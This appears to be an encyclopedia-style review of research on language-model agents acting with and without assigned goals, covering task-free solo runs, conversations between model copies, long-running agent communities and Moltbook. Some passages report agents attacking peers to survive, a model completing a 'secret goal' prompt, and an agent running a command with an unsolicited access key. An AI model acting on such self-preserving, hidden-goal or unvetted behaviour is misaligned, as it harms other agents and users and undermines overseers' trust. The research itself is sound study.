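# AI agents interacting with and without assigned goals in shared environments

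## What does it mean for AI agents to interact with or without a goal?

"AI agent" now usually means a language model that runs in a loop with tools and usually a memory, so it can act repeatedly instead of answering once and stopping, as a chatbot does. Groups of these agents now share chat rooms, code repositories, markets and simulated towns. The people who set up a group sometimes give it an objective or build in a profit or a score, and sometimes tell the agents to do as they like. Researchers compare these cases to find out how much of a group's behaviour comes from its goal, and how much from the model, the prompt, the surroundings and the other agents.

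Definitions of an AI agent disagree about whether it needs a goal. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts "to achieve certain goals", so an agent without a goal would be a contradiction in terms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) requires only that an agent act, observe the effect, and use that feedback to adapt what it does next. A program can do all of that without being given a goal, so the weaker definition is the usable one here.

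### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The rest of an agent is ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, or the harness by van Duijn and colleagues. The scaffold assembles the text for each call to the model, known as the context, carries out the tool calls that the model writes, and calls the model again with the results. The context usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the designer's standing instructions on who the agent is, what it may do and, if the designer has an outcome in mind, what it should bring about.

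Context is limited in length and normally lasts only as long as the run, so most scaffolds add a memory. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent with two. A buffer held every message of the current run and was emptied at the end of it, while a file on disk, which the agent could write to on demand, carried over to the next run. When the agent finished a task but didn't record it in the file, it set itself the same task again in the next run. When a user told it which tasks to prefer, it complied for one run and then lost the advice because it hadn't saved it. Someone reading only the transcripts might have taken the repetition for a fixed interest, when the agent had repeated the task because it had no record of finishing it.

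A shared environment is any state that several agents can read or change, such as a chat, a file store, a market or a map. Agents can affect one another through it without exchanging messages, as when one edits a file and another reads it an hour later. They also sometimes start using a shared store without being told to. This is part of why Zhang and colleagues compare the model's role in an agent's behaviour to the brain's role in human action, since each makes behaviour possible without determining it.

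### Rewards in a shared world

Before language models, researchers studied many agents in one environment mostly through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. The field's standard model is the Markov game, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) defines as having $N$ agents and a set of states $S$, such as all the possible positions on a board. Each agent $i$ has a set of actions $A_i$. At every step, all the agents act at once, and a transition rule $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the current state $s$ and the agents' combined actions $a$. Agent $i$ then receives a numerical reward, $R_i(s, a, s')$. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each agent looks for a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to its actions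 in each state, with the highest expected discounted sum of its rewards.

The next state depends on what every agent does, so an agent can't evaluate its policy without knowing the others' policies. The usual solution concept is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

Interactions can be classified by the agents' reward functions. If $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_N$, the agents have a shared goal. If the rewards sum to zero, they compete, and one agent's gain is another's loss. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls a case "mixed-motive" when each agent has its own reward and has reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Unstructured interaction falls outside this classification because nobody has specified any $R_i$, though the states, actions and transition rule are still defined.

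For an agent that learns only from reward, the omission is fatal. Strictly speaking its learning problem is undefined. Filling the gap with zeros does not help, as Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, makes plain. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,]$$

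Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $r$ is the reward just received. If the estimates start at zero and $r$ is always zero, the estimates stay at zero, and all actions have equal estimated value in every state. Policy-gradient methods, the other main family, adjust the policy in proportion to the same long-run values. When those values are zero, the gradient is also zero, so the policy doesn't change from its initial state, which is usually close to random.

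However, evolution can shape behaviour without a reward. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes simulated agents that evolved long-distance resource gathering with no explicit goal or reward signal, given rich sensory input and a large, stable world. In evolution, lineages that fail to reproduce disappear, which selects among behaviours as a reward otherwise would. An empty $R_i$ therefore leaves a learner idle only if nothing else in the set-up selects among behaviours.

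### Why a language model acts anyway

A language-model agent already has a policy when a run begins. Its developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents (pre-training), then train it further on dialogues and feedback until it answers as a helpful assistant (post-training). The agent can act without receiving any reward during the run, because the model produces a continuation for any context and the scaffold turns that continuation into an action. A model's default behaviour is what it tends to do when its instructions leave the choice open.

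Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that default inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, averaged its internal activations for each character, and computed the main directions along which the characters differ. In all three models, the largest direction ran from fantastical figures to assistant-like roles. The models' ordinary manner was within 3% of the full range from the assistant end. Coding and other bounded tasks kept a model near that end. Conversations that pressed it to reflect on its own workings moved it away, and when the researchers directly shifted the activations far in that direction, the models often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

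An agent without an assigned task has no bounded work to limit its drift unless it invents some, so there is reason to expect more drift in unstructured runs. However, Lu and colleagues studied conversations with users, not groups of agents.

The tasks that agents invent for themselves also reflect their training. When Nachkov and colleagues let an agent running on the small model Qwen3-4B choose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs that test for perfect squares. These are standard exercises in programming courses, and the researchers attribute the agent's choices to how common such tasks are in the training data.

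### Five settings, from no task to open conflict

Experimenters who work with language-model agents rarely write down an $R_i$. They state goals in prose or, to varying degrees, leave them out. In the table below, the no-task prompt comes from *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025), and the treasure prompt comes from *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). The other three prompts are invented examples.

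| Setting | Reward functions | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No task | None | "You have no external task and can do what you want" |
| A role but no collective goal | None stated; the role may suggest one | "You are Mara, the town's baker. Live your life." |
| A private goal, with no mention of others | One $R_i$ per agent, written as if it were alone | "Your task is to go to the north (y-1) and collect the treasure" |
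| A shared goal | $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_N$ | "You are one of four editors. Finish the article together by noon." |
| Conflicting goals or incentives | The $R_i$ at least partly opposed | "You run one of three petrol stations. Earn more than the other two." |

Real experiments do not always fit one row of the table. The residents of Emergence World, a simulated town, have no common goal, but they have roles, and a role such as baker or police officer already implies what doing well would look like. Two agents that each receive the treasure prompt as a private goal can be rivals however the prompt is worded, because there may be only one treasure. In December 2025, AI Digest (2025) told the agents in the AI Village, a long-lived group it runs: "Each agent: choose your own goal and pursue it!" This instruction required each agent to have a goal but let it decide what the goal was.

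Even a prompt that assigns no task can steer the agent. In the no-task prompt, Szeider also describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and adds that it must "proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that then starts a research project has arguably done as it was told. Nachkov and colleagues found that such wording can matter a lot. Their agent did not look through the files around it unless the system prompt encouraged it to, and with that encouragement it often got stuck rereading the same files.

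### Goals that nobody announced

The rules of an environment can also give agents a goal. Masumori and Ikegami placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents forage for food. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and a food source provided fifty. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or attack and kill a neighbour for its energy. The prompt contained rules, including "If your energy drops below zero, you die", but no instruction to survive. The agents still foraged, and they reproduced when reproduction was possible.

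In a harsher test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and shared its energy in 83.3%. GPT-4.1 did neither. When the experimenters added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 50% with or without it. The reported averages and spreads are consistent with six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o went from five attacks in six trials to one in six. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, so the result is suggestive but needs a bigger sample.

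Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop as a sign that the aggression reflects a real survival instinct that the models acquired from training on human writing. The drop could also occur because the model continues whatever kind of story the prompt seems to begin, and one sentence changes what kind of story that is. The agents could also infer what counted as doing well from a scoreboard-like status panel, which showed their "Age (steps survived)" and a list of their descendants at each step. The experiment does show that omitting the word "survive" from a prompt doesn't remove survival from the situation. In the terms used for these studies, the agents had no assigned objective but did have an incentive, which is a consequence built into the environment that rewards some actions.

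*TerraLingua* (2026) presents a persistent world where language-model agents have scarce resources and limited lifespans, so that their actions have consequences, unlike in earlier simulations.

An agent's persona may also give it goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model which has learned to predict stories, speeches and forum threads has had to learn the aims of the characters in them, and that post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, a character has goals, and the model can fill in any that are missing. In one test, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it, with words about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. The researchers consider it extremely implausible that post-training had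 encouraged that particular goal, and much likelier that the model drew on well-known depictions of AI. They leave open how much of a model's behaviour the account covers. In experiments on groups, a designer who names an agent "merchant" or "rebel" has indicated something about its aims.

### Having a goal and acting as if one had it

The goal an agent has been assigned can differ from what its behaviour seems aimed at. An agent may not appear to pursue its assigned goal, or it may appear to pursue a goal that nobody assigned.

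Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied agents that had a goal but did not fully pursue it. They first tested how accurately a model could estimate a block's height from noisy measurements. Then they asked it to build the tallest possible two-block tower, which requires the same skill, and compared the result with what its measured ability should have allowed. A score of 1 meant the model fully used its abilities, and 0 meant it did no better than random choice. Most models fell short, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task, and encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat. The best performers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now several generations old, so the scores are little guide to current agents, but the distinction between having an ability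 and using it for a given goal still applies.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case. An agent running on GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square on a grid, and some grids also contained a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, though nobody had asked it to, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short paths to the goal, the agent collected it 67.3% of the time. An observer who couldn't see the prompt might well have concluded that collecting the key was one of the agent's goals.

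MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a formal way to ask how far behaviour looks aimed at something. Their idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Take a candidate goal, written as a utility function $U$ that scores outcomes. Work out how an agent pursuing $U$ would behave at each level of competence, assuming nothing else about it, so that it is otherwise as random as possible. Pick the level that best predicts what the real agent did, and measure how much better the prediction is than a blind guess. For a sequence of decisions with $|A|$ options each, this gives

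$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy, $\pi_\beta$ is the predicted one, and $\beta$ sets the competence: at zero the predicted agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action ever more reliably. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

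The paper's example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the probability this prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. For a prediction that gives each direction a probability of 50%, the average is −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0.

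MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has some odd properties. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as far from accidental. The score depends heavily on which outcomes one tests, so a low score may only mean that the agent is pursuing a different goal. Any deterministic agent gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little. For a group of agents, this suggests testing against the state of the shared environment (who holds the money, which files exist) before drawing conclusions from what they say in chat.

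Goal-directedness is harder to measure in groups. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) put a second mouse into the maze. If both mice want to reach the cheese first, the best move for one depends on what the other does, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may be bad at smelling it. The measure was built for a single decision-maker whose payoff no other agent affects. Game theory can handle two mice, but it has to assume what kind of game they are playing, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and reflects only how well a chosen model fits the system. That conclusion seems stronger than the example requires. One can hold the other agents' policies fixed and get a definite score for a single agent, but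 the score applies only to those policies and may soon be out of date in a group whose members keep reacting to one another.

### Why anyone runs agents without goals

One reason to run agents without a goal is to learn what they do by default. Deployed agents often go for a while without clear instructions because the task was ambiguous, an error interrupted it, or the work ran out. Szeider presents his task-free runs as a baseline for predicting what agents will do at such moments. Another reason is to see whether institutions or a shared culture form in a simulated society, as in *TerraLingua*. Instructing the agents to form them would spoil the result.

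The most ambitious reason to leave out an assigned goal is open-ended discovery, the hope that a search with no fixed target will find things nobody would have thought to ask for. *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) proposes whole societies of generative agents that receive no external reward, are driven by curiosity, and learn alongside people. If curiosity works as an internal reward for novelty, each agent still has an $R_i$, and is "goal-free" only in the sense that no designer chose the outcome. Nachkov and colleagues instead have the agent write its own tasks in plain language before it attempts them. They concede that an agent's implementation and system prompt always constrain it, even when the instruction is as vague as to maximise its long-term creative impact. Their agent was good at solving the tasks it set itself but poor at choosing them, which they attribute to models being trained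 to solve tasks and probably never to set them.

A test with many agents supports the same conclusion. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* recreated Picbreeder, a former website where people evolved pictures together by picking the variants they found interesting, and replaced the people with agents that can see images. The agents had no target image or definition of progress. They kept returning to the same kinds of picture and made smaller conceptual leaps than people had. Giving them diverse personalities widened their search considerably, and in some runs the variety of their pictures approached or matched that of the human archive.

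## What do agents do when nobody gives them a task?

When a group of agents behaves strangely, the cause may be the interactions between them or the individual agents themselves. Running one agent alone, without a task, helps distinguish the two. Szeider did this with six models and found that the agent's behavior depended heavily on the model.

### One agent alone

Most agent loops stop once the model judges that its task is finished. Szeider's agents had no task, so the loop repeated. In each cycle the model reasoned, called tools if it chose to, and wrote a final response. The scaffold then fed this response into the next cycle through a template prompting the agent to reflect and plan. Each cycle also began with the no-task prompt, which described the final response as "a private note to yourself in the next cycle" and ended with "Enjoy!"

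The agent had few tools. It could write, search and delete notes in a memory that lasted for the whole run. It could also message a human operator, who replied but couldn't start a conversation. It could draft code but couldn't run it. Each of the six models had three runs of ten cycles, for a total of 18 runs.

Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it ("systematic production"). In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking ("methodological self-inquiry"), and in seven, it philosophised about its own nature ("recursive conceptualization"). The last two columns of the table show features of the set-up that could have affected the result.

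| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy | Messages to operator, per run | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 | 0.2 |

In one of the o3 runs, the agent developed a project of its own in some detail. It began with ant colonies, whose scent trails have inspired algorithms for finding short routes. By the third cycle it had proposed a "negative pheromone" that would mark bad routes. It wrote the idea up as pseudocode, worked out when a toy version with two paths would be stable, and drafted a simulation in Python. Since it couldn't run the script, it checked the code by reasoning through it and found four bugs.

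In one run, a Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own behavior. It forecast that its first action in cycle 9 would be a message to the operator, but it instead opened its memory and reread its notes about itself. It called the failed prediction a "fascinating result" and planned a second experiment, in which it would predict only the type of action.

Opus 4.1 immediately began exploring its own nature. One run started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, then moved on to Gödel's theorems, theories of consciousness, chaos theory and finally mortality.

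In 18 runs, no agent complained about its limits or asked the operator for more capabilities, though they could have asked. No agent tried to keep running after its session ended either, but we can learn little from this because they had no tool that would have let them try.

### How much can eighteen runs show?

Szeider describes some of the models as "deterministically" adopting one pattern, but three runs per model can't support that. A model that philosophised in only half of its runs would still have a one-in-eight chance of doing so in all three. The evidence is stronger for the weaker claim that the models differ. If the 18 labels were shuffled at random, three or more models would each show a single pattern in all their runs only about 1% of the time.

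That calculation treats the runs as independent, which is doubtful. The temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, was between 0 and 0.2. At such low settings a model tends to give much the same answer to the same prompt, so three runs from one prompt partly repeat each other. However, Grok 4 produced one run of each kind even at temperature 0, so small early differences can evidently lead to a different kind of run.

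The calculation also assumes that the labels are right, and Szeider gives no procedure for assigning them. Some runs could fit more than one label. One of the three Opus runs carried out experiments on forgetting but is labeled philosophy. If it were labeled self-experiment, the Opus runs would no longer all share one pattern. Grok's "project" was a system for simulating emotions, which Szeider concedes had philosophical undertones.

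The operator may also have influenced what the agents chose to explore. In the Gemini run, the operator explained that the point was to see what "emerges" when an agent is free, and the agent chose emergence as its first topic. That wording may not have mattered much, since the o3 and Opus runs also reached emergence, through ants and the Game of Life, a well-known computer simulation. The operator's influence on the Opus run is harder to dismiss. The operator objected to the agent's use of Gödel's theorems, which turned the agent from loose analogies towards scientific theories. Near the end, the agent asked about their exchange as a game, and the operator answered, "Not an infinite game since I'm mortal". That reply led directly to the agent's closing thoughts about finitude and meaning.

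The three models that sent the operator the most messages produced no projects in nine runs, while the three that sent the fewest produced seven. Agents that philosophise may look for someone to talk to, or an operator who answers questions about an agent's nature may keep it on that subject. Runs in which the operator never replied would help distinguish between these explanations.

The system prompt leaned towards exploration. It was the same for every model, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it may well explain why they all kept busy. Almost all the facts it gave the agent were about the agent itself: that it existed in cycles, had a memory, and would read its own notes. This made introspection an obvious place to start, though GPT-5 and o3 had the same facts and built things anyway.

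### Two copies of one model

Anthropic tested the smallest possible group, two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other. It described the results in the model's system card, the technical report released with the model in May 2025. The prompts were short and open-ended, such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to poetry and spirituality. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or almost entirely blank messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, Anthropic found the word "consciousness" in every conversation, an average of 96 times, and "eternal" in all but one. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of the conversations,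 but one of those contained 2,725 of them.

Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor state is a pattern that many different starting points lead to and that a system seldom leaves. There is good evidence that many starting points lead to this one, because it also appeared when the model had something else to do. In automated safety tests that gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions reached the state within 50 turns. In one of these, the model began by planning a criminal network, including cryptocurrency laundering, and ended with lines about a gateless gate. There is less evidence that the model seldom leaves the state, because a conversation that stops at turn 30 gives little time to see whether it would.

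Anthropic's researchers found this behavior without looking for it. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Sam Bowman recalled that he and his colleague Kyle Fish had seen such transcripts online without quite knowing what they were, and that it was a big surprise to see them in ordinary experiments.

Retellings tend to conflate two findings. For example, the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* claims that about 100% of conversations between copies of a model progress to the bliss state. Anthropic reported that 90 to 100% of conversations turned to consciousness, but said only that "most" reached the spiritual ending.

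The copies reached the chanting and silence in most conversations only when they had to keep talking. When Anthropic let them end the conversation at any point, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other warmly, but they typically said goodbye before reaching that stage.

### Later models end elsewhere

In April 2026, for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several Claude models, with various wordings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". It then identified each conversation's main topic and the state in which it ended.

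Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 or of Mythos Preview. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation they were having (50%). Opus 4.6 mostly discussed how far the exchange was a performance (46%), and Mythos Preview discussed uncertainty, usually about its own experience (50%). Mythos Preview often opened by asking the other copy how things felt and asking for an unrehearsed answer.

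Among conversations between copies of Opus 4.1, 32% ended in spiritual bliss, but none did from the 4.5 generation onwards. Each model had 200 conversations, so a true rate above about 1.5% is unlikely for the later models. The average number of emoji per conversation fell from 1,306 with Opus 4.1 to 0.2 with Opus 4.5.

The two system cards' figures for consciousness, nearly 100% in 2025 and under 5% in 2026, are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The 2025 figure includes every conversation that turned to consciousness. The 2026 figure gives each conversation a single main topic, so one that spent ten turns on consciousness and twenty on gratitude and verse would count in the first figure but might not count in the second. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of third-party notes on the Mythos Preview card, puts consciousness at about 35% for Opus 4 on the newer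 measure, compared with 90 to 100% on the older one. The criteria for endings also differ. In 2025, themes of cosmic unity were enough, whereas the 2026 category describes long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Comparisons within the 2026 card are therefore more reliable for changes between generations, and they show a large change.

The newer models still haven't become purposeful. Anthropic noticed that the copies opened some conversations by inventing a small task or question, but this structure faded within a few turns. After that, they either signalled that the conversation should end or fell into loops. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% and 57% of conversations, respectively. Copies of Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but they spent the end of 55% of their conversations discussing their failure to end them. In one,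 they wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One copy promised to let its partner have the last word and the partner accepted, but the first copy then replied again with a turtle.

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Anthropic judged the model's welfare to be broadly similar to that of earlier models in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. The card's contents list interviews, task preferences and expressions of emotion, but have no heading for conversations between copies. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the welfare assessment of the next version "contained few surprises". These sources do not establish how two copies of a current model would end a conversation. The April figures are a poor basis for guessing, given how much changed between Opus 4.1 and the 4.5 generation.

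### Why the conversations go where they go

Anthropic reported that the bliss state emerged without any intentional training for it. Four explanations are on offer, and they are partly compatible.

Perhaps the copies had nothing else to discuss. Two copies of one model have the same knowledge and much the same opinions, and in these experiments neither had any news to share. Almost the only thing they could remark on was that both were AI systems, and they did so in their opening messages. This would explain why conversations between copies start with the nature of AI, and why an invented task doesn't last. It can't be the full explanation, because the copies of Opus 4.6 had just as little to talk about and rarely settled on consciousness. It also doesn't easily explain the 13% of safety tests that reached bliss from an assigned task. Researchers could test the idea directly by giving each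 copy a different document or history and seeing whether the spiritual turn disappears.

Another possible explanation is the character that post-training gives a model. An assistant trained to be warm, curious and open-minded about its own nature will presumably behave that way towards its copy, and the copy will respond in kind. On this view, the content of the conversations should change when the training changes, even if the experiment stays the same. Anthropic found such changes across generations of Claude. The solo runs also fit this explanation. All three of Szeider's Opus 4.1 agents philosophised about themselves without a copy to talk to, and all three Sonnet 4 agents made themselves their subject in one way or another, so these models did not need a partner to arrive at the topic. But successive Claude models differ in much more than character, including their size and the text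 they learned from. To isolate the effect of character, someone would have to give one pre-trained model two different characters and run the conversations again.

A third explanation is that small biases accumulate. Each message may be slightly warmer, or slightly more abstract, than the one before it. A human partner would change the subject or end the conversation, but a copy has the same bias and pushes the conversation further in the same direction. Over 30 turns the shift can be large, and the mechanism is simple enough to model numerically. It accounts for the order of events, from philosophy to gratitude to silence, and for the mildness of conversations that end at turn seven. It doesn't explain why the bias has the direction it does. Training is the obvious source of the bias, so this explanation depends partly on the previous one.

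Anthropic also has some evidence of what happens when the model isn't talking to a copy that amplifies its behavior. Its testers repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi". After about seven confused turns, the model would start producing some form of entertainment, usually a story, which escalated over 50 to 100 turns. In one story, the animals of "Hi-topia" faced the villain Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Eventually the replies shrank to an emoji or two, or to "hi". Both the escalation and the collapse can happen with a partner who contributes nothing, presumably because the model's own earlier messages are also part of its input.

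In a more anecdotal test of the same kind, Opus 4 responded to repeated greetings with fun facts about each number, not with talk of cosmic unity. If that result is typical, Opus 4 reaches bliss only with a partner that answers in kind. It would be informative to pair it with a model that lacks the tendency, or to start two copies of Opus 4 from a long conversation about a topic such as drainage and check whether they still reach bliss.

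The last explanation is that the model likes these conversations. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, it described them as positive and joyous, if there was any experience behind them, and concluded that such conversations should continue. This is weak evidence, because a model's reports about itself depend so much on the text in its context. Szeider tested this by replacing the model at the end of a run with another, which inherited the first model's history as if it were its own, and asking the new model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (like a mature human's). Grok 4 gave itself 1.0 on average when the history was Grok's and 9.3 when it was Sonnet's. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 often raises a related worry about itself, that it may answer positively only because it was trained to.

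When copies of Opus 4 could leave the conversation, they left before the bliss began. This behavior is more informative than what the models said about the bliss, and it counts against a preference for such conversations. But the copies may not have known what they were missing, or saying goodbye politely may itself be a trained habit. A better test could adapt Anthropic's experiment on Opus 4's preferences, in which the model chose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, with options such as "Do nothing" as a baseline. One option could be another thirty turns with a copy, with a sample transcript attached so that the model knows what it is choosing. If it kept picking that option over tasks that it otherwise rates highly, the case for a preference would be much stronger.

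On present evidence, training probably determines where the agents' conversations drift, their replies to each other intensify the drift, and having no way to end the conversation lets it continue. Uninterrupted time seems to matter even for agents with a job, since the agents that ran a shop in Anthropic's Project Vend also drifted into talk of transcendence when they chatted overnight.

### Six agents left running

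*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that had been running for about twelve weeks by mid-June 2026, with internet access, long-term memories and no assigned task. The agents called sami and uro used Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne used Gemini 3.1 Pro, me used GPT-5.4, and nyx used the small open model Gemma 4 26B. They talked to one another and to the researchers on Discord, a chat platform, and each woke at intervals whether or not anyone had written to it.

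The agents did have an incentive, because every model call cost money from the agent's budget, and an agent that ran out counted as dead in the experiment. Early on, the researchers set one agent to wake every five minutes, and it spent most of its daily allowance waking at night and going back to sleep. After they lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami. It also rewrote the file that describes who it is, which it reads each time it wakes, to begin with a good-morning message to its next self.

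To measure how much the agents did on their own initiative, Masumori and colleagues classified about 10,500 Discord messages. They counted a message as a reaction if anyone else had written in the previous 15 minutes and as spontaneous otherwise. At first, nearly all messages were reactions. As more agents joined, they reacted more to each other but still wrote few spontaneous messages.

This behaviour depended heavily on the system prompt. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, whose default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant, stated "You have no independent goals", and included an instruction to stay silent when idle. In late April the researchers removed these instructions and told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. They also changed the labels in the agents' transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other".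 Spontaneous messages rose steeply and eventually made up most of the total. Masumori and colleagues accept that they can't cleanly separate emergent behaviour from the effects of the new wording, especially as they were changing other parts of the system at the time. The agents could also find the project's online description of them as artificial life.

In Szeider's solo runs, the prompt encouraged exploration, and all 18 agents kept themselves busy. OpenClaw's prompt told agents to keep quiet unless needed, and they mostly did. How much an agent does without a task seems to depend a good deal on whether its instructions allow it to be idle.

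The 15-minute rule makes the later figures harder to interpret. From 9 May, after none of the agents had managed to support itself, the researchers paid each a basic income of $15 a day. The number of messages fell, and the spontaneous share stayed high. But in a quieter channel, fewer messages fall within 15 minutes of another by chance, so the share can stay high without the agents showing any more initiative. The rule also counts slow replies as spontaneous. Reading the messages to see what each one responds to would give a better measure.

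Away from the chat, the agents produced a lot of work. Uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and liv turned artificial-life models into animations made of text characters. Sami wrote essays, collected twenty of them in a book, and sold one copy to a stranger for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned on its own. Outsiders prompted some of the agents' activity. Sami made a small game largely because someone on a forum had asked for one. More worryingly, liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it.

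To find out whether the agents were becoming distinct individuals, Masumori and colleagues turned each piece of text into a list of 768 numbers that represents its content, so that similar texts lie close together. They then calculated a silhouette score. For a text $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance from the same agent's other texts, and $b_i$ its average distance from the texts of the most similar other agent. The score is

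$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

An average near 0 means that readers can't tell from the texts which agent wrote them, and an average near 1 means that each agent's texts are clearly distinct from the others'. For work that the agents did without an incoming message, the average started near 0 in early April, peaked in mid-May, and then settled well above its starting level. For conversation on Discord, it stayed near 0 throughout.

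The difference probably comes from what each agent was reading. In the chat, everyone responds to the same recent messages, as the copies of Opus 4 did, and the agents settle into a shared manner even though they run on four different models. When an agent works alone, its context is full of its own notes, plans and earlier output. After a week of composing music, its memory is about music, and it draws on that memory to compose more. Masumori and colleagues caution that the score reflects the agents' concerns and behavior, and doesn't establish a stable personality.

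Some of the separation may also come from the models, since an agent on Gemini could develop different interests from one on Claude regardless of what its memory contained. Sami and uro both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, and one became an essayist while the other became a composer. Scoring those two against each other, and liv against ne, would show how far agents on the same model can diverge through memory alone.

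## Do large crowds of agents without a common goal form a society?

The six OpenLife agents wrote alike in their shared chat and became less alike when they worked alone. A crowd of thousands might develop customs, leaders and a common memory, which is roughly what people mean by a society. Early evidence came from Chirper.ai, a social network where about 65,000 agents, running on a preset choice of models, posted to one another for months. Since January 2026, most of the evidence has come from Moltbook, a forum whose agents belong to thousands of different people.

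### A forum for agents

Moltbook copies the design of Reddit. Agents write posts in topic communities called submolts, comment on posts and other comments, vote, and follow one another. Upvotes add to an agent's karma, a running score of approval. People can read the forum, but only agents are allowed to post.

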